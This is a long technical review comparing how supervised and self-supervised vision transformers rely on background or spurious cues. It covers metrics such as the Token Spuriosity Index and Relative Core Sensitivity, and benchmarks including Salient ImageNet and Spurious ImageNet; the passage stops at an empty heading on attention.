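Kang and colleagues measure reliance by deleting patches from a photograph one at a time and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. They applied the method to three ViT-B/16 classifiers: one supervised, one pretrained with DINO and one pretrained with MAE. All three classified the same ImageNet photographs, so any difference between their scores comes from the models. The study first appeared in September 2025 as *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, and a revised, peer-reviewed version followed in April 2026.

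### The influence of one patch

A vision transformer accepts any number of tokens, so an experimenter can leave one out and run the network on the other 195. Let $\hat y$ be the model's confidence in the true class for the whole image, and $\hat y_{-k}$ its confidence without token $k$. The influence of that token is

$$\delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}.$$

If removing one patch lowers the confidence in "cow" from 0.90 to 0.84, that patch has an influence of 0.06. The influence is negative if the confidence rises. Repeating this for every patch gives a map of influence across the image and takes 197 runs of the network per photograph.

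Kang and colleagues tested whether the maps pick out patches that matter by comparing them with GradCAM, a common method that derives a heatmap from the gradients of the class score. Masking the 20 patches with the highest influence lowered the confidence by an average of 0.20 for the supervised model, 0.21 for DINO and 0.08 for MAE. Masking GradCAM's top 20 lowered it by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04. The comparison somewhat favours token influence, because the test closely resembles the procedure that produced its ranking.

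Removing one patch at a time can miss a cue that many patches share. Suppose a classifier responds to water anywhere in the picture, and 150 patches show water. Deleting any one of them leaves 149, so each has zero influence, even though deleting them all would change the answer. Kang and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit among contributors by considering every combination of them. Token influence measures each token's effect on its own and leaves out interactions. The method is therefore better at finding compact cues, such as the watermarks it flagged in several ImageNet photographs, than diffuse ones such as grass or sky.

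### Missingness bias

Researchers more often test a region's importance by covering it, but the covering can also affect the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called this error missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. It occurs when a model responds to the way a feature was removed as well as to its absence. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of black squares. When they deleted the tokens instead, a small vision transformer either still predicted "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

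Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, as more patches were blacked out. The vision transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. A convolutional network's input must be a complete grid of pixels, so patches can't be deleted from it. They are easy to delete from a vision transformer's input, which is why Kang and colleagues chose deletion.

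Jain and colleagues tested only supervised models, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small, and deletion may not remove the bias in every setting. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue images. In one brain scan, masking irrelevant regions changed the model's prediction from "tumor", which was correct, to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They tried blocking attention to the missing patches, which comes close to deleting them, but a simple linear correction to the model's output scores often reduced the bias more.

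Sridhar and colleagues removed up to fifteen sixteenths of an image, whereas Kang and colleagues remove one patch out of 196. Removing a single patch presumably introduces much less bias, but the effects Kang and colleagues are trying to measure are also much smaller, typically a few hundredths of confidence or less.

### The Token Spuriosity Index

ImageNet supplies bounding boxes, rectangles that annotators drew around the labelled objects. Kang and colleagues use them to divide the tokens into a set $B_{\text{in}}$ inside the box and a set $B_{\text{out}}$ outside it, with $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ members. The Token Spuriosity Index (TSI) divides the influence of the outside tokens by that of the inside tokens. It has an average version and a maximum version:

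$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k \in B_{\text{out}}} \delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{k \in B_{\text{in}}} \delta_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in B_{\text{out}}} \delta_k}{\max_{k \in B_{\text{in}}} \delta_k}.$$

A score below 1 means that patches in the box have more influence, and a score above 1 means that patches outside it do.

Suppose an image has twelve patches. Four are in the box, with influences of 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Outside the box, a watermark patch has an influence of 0.09, two others have 0.01 and −0.02, and the remaining five have zero. The average influence is 0.03 inside and 0.01 outside, so the A-TSI is 0.33. The maximum is 0.06 inside and 0.09 outside, so the M-TSI is 1.5. Judged by A-TSI, the classifier mostly uses the object, but the M-TSI is above 1 because the most influential patch is the watermark.

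Negative influences can also cancel a cue's contribution to A-TSI. If the patch with an influence of −0.02 had −0.10 instead, the outside average and the A-TSI would both be zero, although the watermark would matter as much as before. Kang and colleagues recommend M-TSI for finding spurious signals when the influences come from token removal, and A-TSI when they come from substitutes that take less computation, such as attention maps.

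### Scores on ImageNet

The ImageNet validation set contains 50,000 photographs. Kang and colleagues excluded about 11,200 whose boxes cover nearly the whole image, since those leave hardly any outside to measure. All three models classified 26,317 of the others correctly, and at least one model misclassified the remaining 12,458. The average scores were:

| Photographs | Score | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
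|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On the photographs that every model classified correctly, MAE has the highest TSI scores, slightly above the supervised model's, while DINO's are little more than half those of the other two. Kang and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training does not necessarily reduce reliance on spurious signals. This follows from MAE's scores if TSI measures that reliance as they intend.

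M-TSI varies far more between individual photographs than its average does between models. On the correctly classified photographs, its standard deviation is 0.76 for the supervised model, 0.64 for DINO and 0.69 for MAE. But with 26,317 photographs, each average has a standard error of only about 0.005, so even the gap of 0.04 between MAE and the supervised model is unlikely to be due to which photographs the dataset contains. However, there is only one model per method, and a second MAE model trained from a different random start might differ from the first by more than 0.04. Standard errors over photographs don't measure that variation. It is much less likely to explain the gap between DINO and the others, which is about 0.3.

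The averages for photographs with at least one error are harder to interpret because they do not isolate each model's own mistakes. For example, a photograph that only DINO misclassified also counts towards the supervised model's average. Kang and colleagues state that scores are generally lower on correctly classified photographs. This is true of M-TSI for all three models, but A-TSI is lower on those photographs only for DINO. It is higher for the supervised model (0.54 against 0.51) and MAE (0.61 against 0.49).

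Ratios also become unstable when a model's initial confidence is low. Among misclassified photographs, the supervised model's average M-TSI was 1.13 where its confidence was below 25%, and 0.77 where it was between 50% and 75%. DINO and MAE show the same pattern, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that models rely more on the surroundings when their confidence is low. That may be right, but dividing by a change in confidence close to zero would also produce more extreme ratios.

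The correctly classified photographs therefore give the cleaner comparison, but they exclude every photograph on which a spurious signal misled any of the three models. A model could rely on water to recognize waterbirds and still correctly classify every waterbird photographed with a lake. Its errors would be on photographs of waterbirds on land, which are in the other group.

### Object size

The two versions of TSI respond to the size of the object in opposite ways. These are the averages on the photographs that all three models classified correctly:

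| Patches in the box | M-TSI, supervised | M-TSI, DINO | M-TSI, MAE | A-TSI, supervised | A-TSI, DINO | A-TSI, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Kang and colleagues attribute the high M-TSI for small objects to models relying more on irrelevant features when the object takes up less of the image. Chance explains part of the effect, because M-TSI would fall as objects get larger even for a model that ignored the difference between object and background. If a patch's influence had nothing to do with its location, the most influential patch would lie outside the box 90% of the time when the box covers 20 of the 196 patches, and 29% of the time when it covers 140.

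They also describe A-TSI as consistent across sizes, but the supervised model's score rises from 0.37 to 0.64. A plausible reason is that a large object has many patches that can stand in for one another. If an elephant fills 140 patches, deleting one has little effect, which lowers the average inside the box and raises the ratio.

Neither effect explains DINO's low scores, because all the models were tested with the same boxes and DINO scores lowest in every size group on both measures. MAE has a higher M-TSI than the supervised model for most object sizes, but for the smallest objects the supervised model scores slightly higher, at 0.88 against 0.86.

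### The box as a stand-in for the object

A rectangle around a horse also contains the grass between its legs and any rein that crosses its neck, and TSI counts these as part of the object. TSI can also count part of the object as background. In two photographs labelled "rapeseed", one annotator boxed a few plants and another boxed the whole field. In the photograph with the small box, a classifier that relies on the rest of the field gets a high score, even though the rest of the field is also rapeseed. Kang and colleagues therefore warn that TSI measures reliance on whatever lies outside the annotation, which is only a proxy for reliance on spurious signals. In some of the classes with the highest scores, such as ping-pong balls, the objects cover hardly more than one patch.

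They tested how much using a rectangle affects the scores by repeating the calculation with segmentation masks, which follow the object's outline. For all three models, M-TSI tended to rise slightly and A-TSI to fall. A tighter outline can exclude an influential patch at the object's edge, which lowers the maximum influence inside the outline and may raise the maximum outside. It also excludes background patches with little influence, which raises the average inside.

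As a further check, Kang and colleagues added noise instead of deleting patches. They used 4,375 photographs from 20 classes, with masks, based on human judgements, that separate core from non-core regions. They added Gaussian noise to one region at a time and defined the noise spuriosity index as the fall in confidence from noise outside the core divided by the fall from noise inside it. They counted this index and the deletion-based one as agreeing on a photograph if both were above 1 or neither was.

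A-TSI agreed with the noise index on 59.5% of photographs for the supervised model, 65.8% for MAE and 79.5% for DINO. For M-TSI, the figures were 62.9%, 67.0% and 77.3%. Kang and colleagues read this as broad consistency between two very different methods, but the figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the indices would agree by chance. If two independent indices were each below 1 on 90% of photographs, they would agree on 82%. DINO's TSI is low on average, so its scores are probably below 1 more often than the other models', and this alone could make its agreement higher. For the supervised model, the two methods disagree about which region dominates on roughly four in ten photographs.

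Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers to classify breast masses in the VinDr-Mammo dataset. TSI identified images in which the models gave weight to areas outside the breast, such as chest fat. This shows a use for the method, but the case study only gives examples and does not compare average scores by pretraining objective. Individual examples may not match the averages. In several ImageNet photographs the researchers show, MAE uses the object and the supervised model uses its surroundings, yet MAE's average score is higher.

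### Some models lose less confidence per patch

Deleting the most influential patch lowers the supervised model's confidence by 0.06 on average, DINO's by 0.05 and MAE's by 0.03. TSI is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect this difference in scale. If a photograph's most influential patch is inside the box and each model behaves according to its averages, multiplying these drops by the average M-TSI gives the drop from deleting the strongest patch outside the box. That drop is about 0.04 for the supervised model and 0.02 for both DINO and MAE. The estimate is rough, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages, but it changes the ranking. MAE relies most on the surroundings relative to the object, but in absolute terms it may rely on the strongest outside patch only half as much as the supervised model does.

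The ratio is preferable because dividing one influence by another removes most of the effect of the model's starting confidence. The same change in a model's internal score can change its confidence by very different amounts. Lowering the log-odds of the true class by 1 reduces a confidence of 0.99 by less than 0.02, but a confidence of 0.80 by about 0.2. Training techniques such as softened labels change how confident a model is, and therefore change the size of every influence.

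The ratio is also easily distorted when influences are small. Suppose one model's strongest patch inside the box has an influence of 0.06 and its strongest patch outside has an influence of 0.02, while another model's influences are half as large. Both have an M-TSI of 0.33. If deletion itself added 0.01 to every influence, the first model's score would rise to 0.43 and the second's to 0.50. Some of MAE's lead over the supervised model could have arisen this way, even if deletion disturbed both models equally.

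Deletion may not disturb the models equally, however, because MAE was pretrained with missing patches. He and colleagues remove the hidden patches from the encoder's input during pretraining, the same operation that Kang and colleagues use. DINO's student also receives partial images. In the default settings that *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes, each image yields eight local crops, which cover between 5% and 32% of its area. A crop of 96 by 96 pixels makes 36 patches with no gaps between them, so DINO's pretraining is less like token removal than MAE's.

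If unfamiliarity with missing patches adds to every influence, it pushes the ratio towards 1. The supervised model's TSI would then be too high compared with those of DINO and MAE, and part of DINO's advantage would come from the test. The results give only limited support to this worry. MAE had the most practice with missing patches, yet it has the highest average scores on the correctly classified photographs. Jain and colleagues also retrained their supervised transformers with a random half of the patches deleted, and the models changed their answers about as often as before when patches were removed. Practice therefore seems to make little difference to whether a prediction flips, but it could still affect changes of a few hundredths, which that test was not designed to detect.

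An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that practice isn't the only reason MAE loses so little confidence. In *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025) trained four ViT-B/16 models to detect polyps in colonoscopy images. Three had been pretrained on ImageNet, one each with supervised learning, DINO and MAE, and then received identical further training. The fourth started from random weights. They repeatedly deleted the patch whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, until its answer changed from "polyp" to "no polyp".

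MAE needed more deletions than the supervised and DINO models, and its most influential patches had less effect. The same was true of the model trained from scratch, which had no masked pretraining. Both models may simply use evidence from more patches. In some examples, patches with no medical relevance were important to a model, particularly MAE and the model trained from scratch. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak did not measure how often this happened, so the examples only weakly support the finding that MAE had a higher TSI on ImageNet.

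### What could explain DINO's score

The polyp models shared a readout, so the readout can't explain differences between them. The ImageNet TSI values are for three complete classifiers, so differences in TSI could come from the pretraining objective, the images, the training recipe or the readout.

All three models were right on the same 26,317 of 38,775 photographs (68%), so MAE's accuracy was at least 68%. A linear probe on MAE features reaches only 73.5% on ImageNet even with the larger ViT-L, and the smaller ViT-B should do worse. If MAE's accuracy were only just above 68%, both other models would have to be right on nearly every photograph that MAE classified correctly. MAE's classifier was more likely fine-tuned, at least in part, than trained as a linear probe.

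In that case labels shaped MAE's features as well as its final layer, which may be why its scores are so close to the supervised model's. If DINO's classifier was a linear probe, DINO was the only one of the three models whose network never learned from labels, and the probe could account for some of its low score. If DINO was fine-tuned like MAE, the difference between the two is stronger evidence that pretraining has an effect.

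Kang and colleagues instead believe that DINO's robustness comes from distillation, which "mostly transfers robust and useful features between teacher and student networks". Their experiment doesn't test this, because it compares complete training methods and never changes one part of DINO alone. Caron and colleagues give the idea partial support with their observation that the teacher performs better than the student throughout training, and so provides better targets. But the teacher is only an average of earlier versions of the student, and if those versions encoded the water behind a duck, the teacher can encode it too.

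MoCo-v3 would be a useful fourth model because it also trains against a moving average of its own weights. A low TSI for MoCo-v3 would fit the distillation account, while a high one would point to something else in DINO, such as its crops. *Two Global Crops Suffice* separates the part of DINO's loss that matches global crops with each other from the part that matches local crops with global ones, to find out where semantic features arise. It does not measure TSI, but measuring it in models trained on each part separately could show whether either part lowers it. Local crops reward a model for inferring a bird from the water. If that reward matters much, training without local crops should reduce reliance on backgrounds.

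DINO's low TSI is compatible with that reward. Lake water usually covers many patches, so deleting one of them removes little information about the lake. DINO could therefore have a low TSI and still rely heavily on the lake as a whole.

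## Corrupting the object or the background

Adding noise to the whole background avoids the weakness of removing single patches, because no clean part of the background is left for the classifier to use. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) added noise either to the object or to everything around it, and counted how often each of 42 ImageNet classifiers still gave the right label. If a classifier relies mostly on the object, noise on the object should lower its accuracy more than noise on the background. The classifiers include transformers trained with labels, as well as DINO, MoCo-v3 and CLIP, but not MAE.

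### Masks for a million photographs

The test requires a mask that marks the object's pixels in every photograph. Outlining a million objects by hand would be expensive, so the researchers took the masks from a trained network, using the method Singla and Feizi (2021) developed in *Salient ImageNet*. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the internal features of such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they picked the five features in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and decided whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose the main object, the feature was labelled core; otherwise it was labelled spurious. One spurious feature of the class "space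 bar" was the other keys of the keyboard, and adding noise to them lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on that class by 46 percentage points.

Singla and colleagues extended the dataset from 232 classes to all 1,000 and called it Salient ImageNet-1M. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class features to be core and 630 to be spurious. In each photograph, a feature's activation map serves as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1. The researchers merge the core features' maps by taking the highest value at each pixel. Because these maps often miss part of the object, the researchers also widen the merged mask by 30 pixels in every direction, almost the width of two patches in ViT-B/16.

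If $x$ is the photograph, $\tilde c$ the widened mask and $z$ random Gaussian noise, the two corrupted versions are

$$x + \sigma\, z \odot (1 - \tilde c) \;\text{ (noise on the surroundings)}, \qquad x + \sigma\, z \odot \tilde c \;\text{ (noise on the object)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ is 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Accuracy on the first version is called core accuracy, because the core features stay clean. Accuracy on the second is called spurious accuracy.

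### Relative Core Sensitivity

The gap between the two accuracies is not a fair measure by itself. A classifier that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, so its gap is small even if it relies entirely on the object. Relative Core Sensitivity (RCS) therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible for a classifier with the same average accuracy under noise:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}.$$

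Here $a_C$ is core accuracy and $a_S$ is spurious accuracy. The denominator is the largest possible gap between them for a given average $\bar a$. If the average is above 50%, core accuracy reaches 100% first as the two move apart, so the gap is at most $2(1 - \bar a)$. If it is below 50%, spurious accuracy reaches zero first, and the gap is at most $2\bar a$. RCS runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means more reliance on the object relative to its surroundings. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

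DINO's ViT-S/16 has a core accuracy of 85.33% and a spurious accuracy of 69.95%, a gap of 15.38 points. The average is 77.64%, so the largest possible gap is 2 × (100 − 77.64) = 44.72 points and the RCS is 34.4. DeiT-S/16 has a core accuracy of 91.44% and a spurious accuracy of 87.06%. Its gap is 4.38 points out of a possible 21.50, which gives an RCS of 20.4.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
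|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, supervised | 87.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 31.2 |
| DeiT-S/16, supervised | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 20.4 |
| ViT-S/16, DINO | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 34.4 |
| ViT-S/16, MoCo-v3 | 84.4% | 73.7% | 46.6% | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 26.8 |
| DeiT-B/16, supervised | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 21.9 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | 87.4% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 28.8 |
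| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 14.5 |

At both sizes, the self-supervised models score slightly higher than the supervised ViT. But the two small supervised models, DeiT and ViT-S, differ by 10.8 points despite sharing an architecture, while DINO and the supervised ViT-S differ by only 3.2. Self-supervision therefore appears to make a large difference when DINO is compared with DeiT, but a small one when it is compared with the supervised ViT-S.

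A difference of 3 points could also be due to chance. When Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 four times in the same way, its RCS varied by about 3.5 points around the average. They did not repeat the training of any transformer.

### Mistakes made without noise

RCS corrects only partly for tolerance to noise. When the average accuracy is above 50%, as it is for every model in the table, the formula simplifies to

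$$\text{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C},$$

where $e_S = 1 - a_S$ and $e_C = 1 - a_C$ are the error rates with noise on the object and on the surroundings. The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. DINO's ViT-S makes 2.05 times as many errors with noise on the object as with noise on the surroundings, and DeiT-S makes 1.51 times as many.

Both error rates include mistakes that the classifier would have made without any noise. DeiT-S misclassifies 6.9% of the clean photographs and 8.6% of those with noisy backgrounds, so about four fifths of the second figure would remain without noise. For DINO the share is about three fifths. These mistakes move the ratio towards 1, and they affect it most in models that are barely affected by noise. A very robust model can therefore get a low RCS for a reason unrelated to backgrounds.

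DINO's lead over DeiT disappears when we count only the accuracy lost to noise. DINO's ViT-S loses 21.2 points when the noise is on the object and 5.8 when it is on the surroundings, a ratio of 3.6. DeiT-S loses 6.0 and 1.6 points, a ratio of 3.7. At small size, the ratio is 3.5 for MoCo-v3 and 3.3 for the supervised ViT. At base size, it is 3.7 for DeiT, 3.3 for the supervised ViT and 3.1 for MoCo-v3. CLIP still has the lowest ratio, at 2.4.

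This ratio is also flawed, because it divides by losses as small as 1.1 points. It is meaningless for a few convolutional networks, such as EfficientNet-B4, whose accuracy rose by 4 points with noise on the surroundings. Still, the ratio shows that DeiT's low RCS is weak evidence of reliance on backgrounds.

The choice of photographs may also lower the scores of supervised models. Salient ImageNet-1M divides ImageNet-1K's training set of 1,281,167 images into 1,054,221 for training and 226,946 for testing, so the classifiers trained on ImageNet had already learned from the test photographs. The labels of those photographs helped train the whole network in a supervised model, but only the linear probe that Singla and colleagues used as the readout in DINO and MoCo-v3. A network that has memorised a photograph might recognise it from whichever part is uncorrupted, which would shrink the gap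 between core and spurious accuracy.

Using a single noise level is another problem. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced the formula, called relative foreground sensitivity, and measured it at seven noise levels between 0.12 and 0.82. Transformers' scores rose with the noise, while ResNets' scores stayed mostly stable. Singla and colleagues used a level of 0.25, near the bottom of this range, where DeiT-S loses only 6 points even when the noise covers the object. A fairer comparison would set the noise separately for each model so that all of them had the same average accuracy.

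### Opposite effects in transformers and ResNets

Singla and colleagues found that self-supervised training raised the mean RCS by 0.10 in transformers, or 10 points on the scale used here, and lowered it by 0.15 in ResNets. The individual models show where the reversal comes from:

| Network | Supervised | DINO | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.4 | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 31.2 (DeiT: 20.4) | 34.4 | 33.9 |

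DINO's score is practically the same in both architectures, but the supervised model's score is much lower in the transformer. DINO therefore scores below the supervised model in ResNets and above it in transformers. Results from convolutional networks, including most of the experiments on feature suppression, can't be assumed to hold for vision transformers, because the supervised model behaves differently there even if DINO doesn't.

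The fall in ResNets is the firmer of the two results. The figure of 0.15 matches the difference between three self-supervised ResNet-50s and all 13 ordinary supervised convolutional networks in the study, which include different designs such as VGG and EfficientNet. But comparing only ResNet-50s gives almost the same difference, with 46.4 for the supervised network and an average of 30.9 for the self-supervised ones. The ratio of accuracy losses is also lower for the self-supervised ResNet-50s, at between 2.8 and 4.2, than for the supervised one, at 4.5.

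The rise in RCS among transformers depends on which supervised models are averaged. Nine of the 14 are DeiT, ConViT and Swin models, which according to Singla and colleagues all follow DeiT's training procedure, and their RCS averages 19.8. The other five are original ViTs and average 29.5. The four self-supervised transformers average 32.5, almost 13 points above the first group but only 3 above the second.

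Patch size also matters. Supervised ViT-S has an RCS of 31.2 with 16-pixel patches and 19.7 with 32-pixel patches, and none of the self-supervised transformers uses the larger patches. Without the two 32-pixel models, the original ViTs average 36.5, which is higher than the self-supervised average. The tiny ViT-T/16, whose accuracy falls to 12% when noise covers the object, raises that average considerably with its RCS of 51.7.

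Singla and colleagues suspect that heavy augmentation causes the low scores of DeiT and its relatives. Many augmentations can damage the object, and a network that often trains on damaged objects may learn to use the background instead. They say this conjecture needs experiments. MAE would be a good test case because its pretraining uses only crops and flips (*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, 2024).

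### Masks from a ResNet and masks drawn by hand

For each feature, crowd workers checked the Salient ImageNet-1M masks on 15 of the 260 photographs that activated it most. The masks marked the same thing across those photographs for 96% of core features and 87% of spurious ones. Partly because the spurious masks were less consistent, Singla and colleagues do not use them to measure RCS. They treat everything outside the widened core mask as background.

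A mask built from a ResNet's features marks the parts of an object that a ResNet responds to. If a transformer recognises a dog by its legs and the ResNet recognises it by its face, the legs may count as background. This could lower the scores of transformers relative to ResNets, but it should matter less when comparing two transformers with different training. Widening the mask creates the opposite error. A strip of background 30 pixels wide counts as part of the object, so the test can miss reliance on something close to the object, such as a horse's rein.

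Moayeri and colleagues avoided both problems with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck, with objects outlined by hand. Every model used a linear probe as its readout and exceeded 90% accuracy. With these masks, transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets, but only at low noise levels. DeiTs still scored far below ViTs, so neither the automatic masks nor the readout can be the only cause of the difference between the two supervised recipes. However, the ViTs had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and the DeiTs only on ImageNet-1K, so the pretraining images and the augmentation are both possible causes.

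They also report that contrastive training lowers the score in both ResNets and transformers. The only contrastive transformers in their study were CLIP models, so the finding doesn't contradict MoCo-v3's higher scores in the later study.

### Replacing the background

ImageNet-9, a benchmark with nine broad classes, replaces the background altogether, whereas adding noise leaves a background such as a lake recognisable. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) describes its variants. "Mixed-Same" pastes an object onto the background of another photograph from the same class, and "Mixed-Rand" pastes it onto a random background. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both variants contain pasted objects, so the gap excludes any loss caused by pasting.

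iBOT, which adds a masked-patch task to DINO's training, reaches 89.7% on Mixed-Same and 81.9% on Mixed-Rand with a ViT-B, according to *Learning from Memory* (2024). The gap of 7.8 points is hard to interpret without a supervised ViT-B tested under the same protocol.

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) made a more closely matched comparison in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They tested ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, either with labels or with MoCo-v3, DINO or MAE, along with several ResNet-50s. Instead of training a readout on labels, they clustered the test images by their features and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes. In ImageNet-9 photographs with random backgrounds, the mismatch between object and background harmed the self-supervised features more than the supervised ones.

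The clustering result is evidence that backgrounds are more prominent in self-supervised features, but it doesn't measure how much a finished classifier relies on them. It seems to conflict with the RCS table, where DINO and MoCo-v3 do at least as well as supervised models. However, clustering groups images by whatever varies most in the features, while a linear probe can give a prominent background a small weight. Supervised pretraining has also arranged the features by ImageNet class, and the test's nine classes are groups of ImageNet classes.

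### Removing the object

For 15 ImageNet classes, including ski, snorkel and hockey puck, workers judged all five features spurious, so Singla and colleagues had no core masks to use. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had workers outline the objects in these classes by hand. The researchers then tried removing each object by greying out its pixels, greying out its whole bounding box, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. Under each method, DeiT-S still chose the original class for more than half of the photographs.

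Objects in these classes tend to be small and off-centre, and the standard crop sometimes removes them entirely. *Corner Cases* (2025) finds a similar pattern in ImageNet, where spurious background cues are stronger when the object is smaller. Hard ImageNet shows how heavily a supervised transformer can rely on an object's surroundings. The original tests covered only DeiT-S and a ResNet-50, so they don't show whether DINO or MAE would do better.

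Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, criticise such edited images because a greyed-out object still has a visible outline, and covering its box can hide much of the scene. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 real photographs for each of 100 classes, all containing a spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives a photograph of the real object a higher probability for the class than it gives a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that could not tell the two kinds of photograph apart would score 0.5.

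Neuhaus and colleagues tested no DINO or MAE transformers. The nearest substitute is BEiT, which also learns by filling in hidden patches but predicts codes for them instead of pixels. All the models in this table were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, supervised, 224 pixels | 81.8% | 0.881 |
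| ViT-B/16, supervised, 384 pixels | 84.2% | 0.905 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised, AugReg recipe | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-B/16, 224 pixels | 85.2% | 0.890 |

BEiT scores 0.009 higher than the supervised model with the same image size. A larger image size raises the supervised score by 0.024, and AugReg, a recipe with more augmentation and regularisation, has the highest score of the four. Here too, scores differ more among the supervised models than between BEiT and its closest supervised counterpart.

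BEiT had also learned from ImageNet-21k labels before its final fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Before that fine-tuning, it scored 0.935, about the same as the AugReg model's 0.931. Fine-tuning then lowered BEiT's score by 0.045 and the AugReg model's by 0.014, so most of the final difference between them arose after self-supervised pretraining ended.

A model can score high and still rely heavily on spurious signals, because the score depends only on how the photographs rank. For example, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L scores 0.93 on the class "quill", but it also gives that label to more than 70% of the photographs that show handwriting and no quill.

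CLIP does better on photographs of this kind than its low RCS would lead one to expect. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP transformers on images that included 50 of the spurious features found by Neuhaus and colleagues, and reports that the transformers were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. So a model may handle background noise poorly and still distinguish a bird feeder from a hummingbird.

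### Watermarks, unusual backgrounds and newer models

ImageNet-W tests reliance on a watermark by printing text across photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) uses a ten-class version in which the watermark is a class name, such as "church", and applies it to DINOv2 and to CLIP and SigLIP, which are both trained on images and captions. *SwordBench* tests ways of steering a model's internal representation away from an unwanted cue, so it first trains classifiers to rely on the watermark by marking training photographs with the name of their own class. It then evaluates only the pairs of class and watermark where the text sharply lowers accuracy. The results therefore don't measure how much each model would have relied on watermarks after ordinary training.

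*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) includes a watermark experiment on chest X-rays that would suit a comparison of pretraining objectives. During training, 81% of the X-rays carried symbols that matched the patient's diagnoses, 9% carried symbols for the diagnoses the patient did not have, and 10% carried none. In one test set, a diagnosis's symbol appears only on X-rays of patients who have the condition, and in another it appears only on X-rays of patients who don't. A model that relies on the symbol does very well on the first and very badly on the second. The paper's self-supervision uses text as well as images, which makes it closer to CLIP than to DINO or MAE.

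DINOv2 is difficult to place in any of these comparisons because no supervised model was trained on the same images. Lowe and colleagues left it out of their study because its 142 million training images are not public and were chosen to cover the same kinds of pictures as the common test sets. DINOv3, released in 2025, was trained on an even larger collection. The matched scores in this section therefore come from older models, mostly from 2020 and 2021.

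CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* also uses, compares accuracy on animals photographed against common and uncommon backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests CLIP's ViT-B/16 on it and argues that a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on the background, nor does high accuracy show that it relies on the animal. Accuracy may drop because photographs with uncommon backgrounds are harder for other reasons, such as poor light or an animal partly out of view. The paper instead measures directly which regions of each photograph CLIP's prediction depends on.

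## Where attention falls

Token removal takes a separate run of the network for every patch, so attention weights, which come from a single run, are a popular substitute. In the last layer, the CLS token takes an average of the patches' values weighted by attention, so heavy attention on the water around a duck looks like reliance on the water. By this measure, DINO relies on the object far more than DeiT does, but attention tracks the influence of patches much better in DINO than in a supervised model.

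### Mass and hit rate

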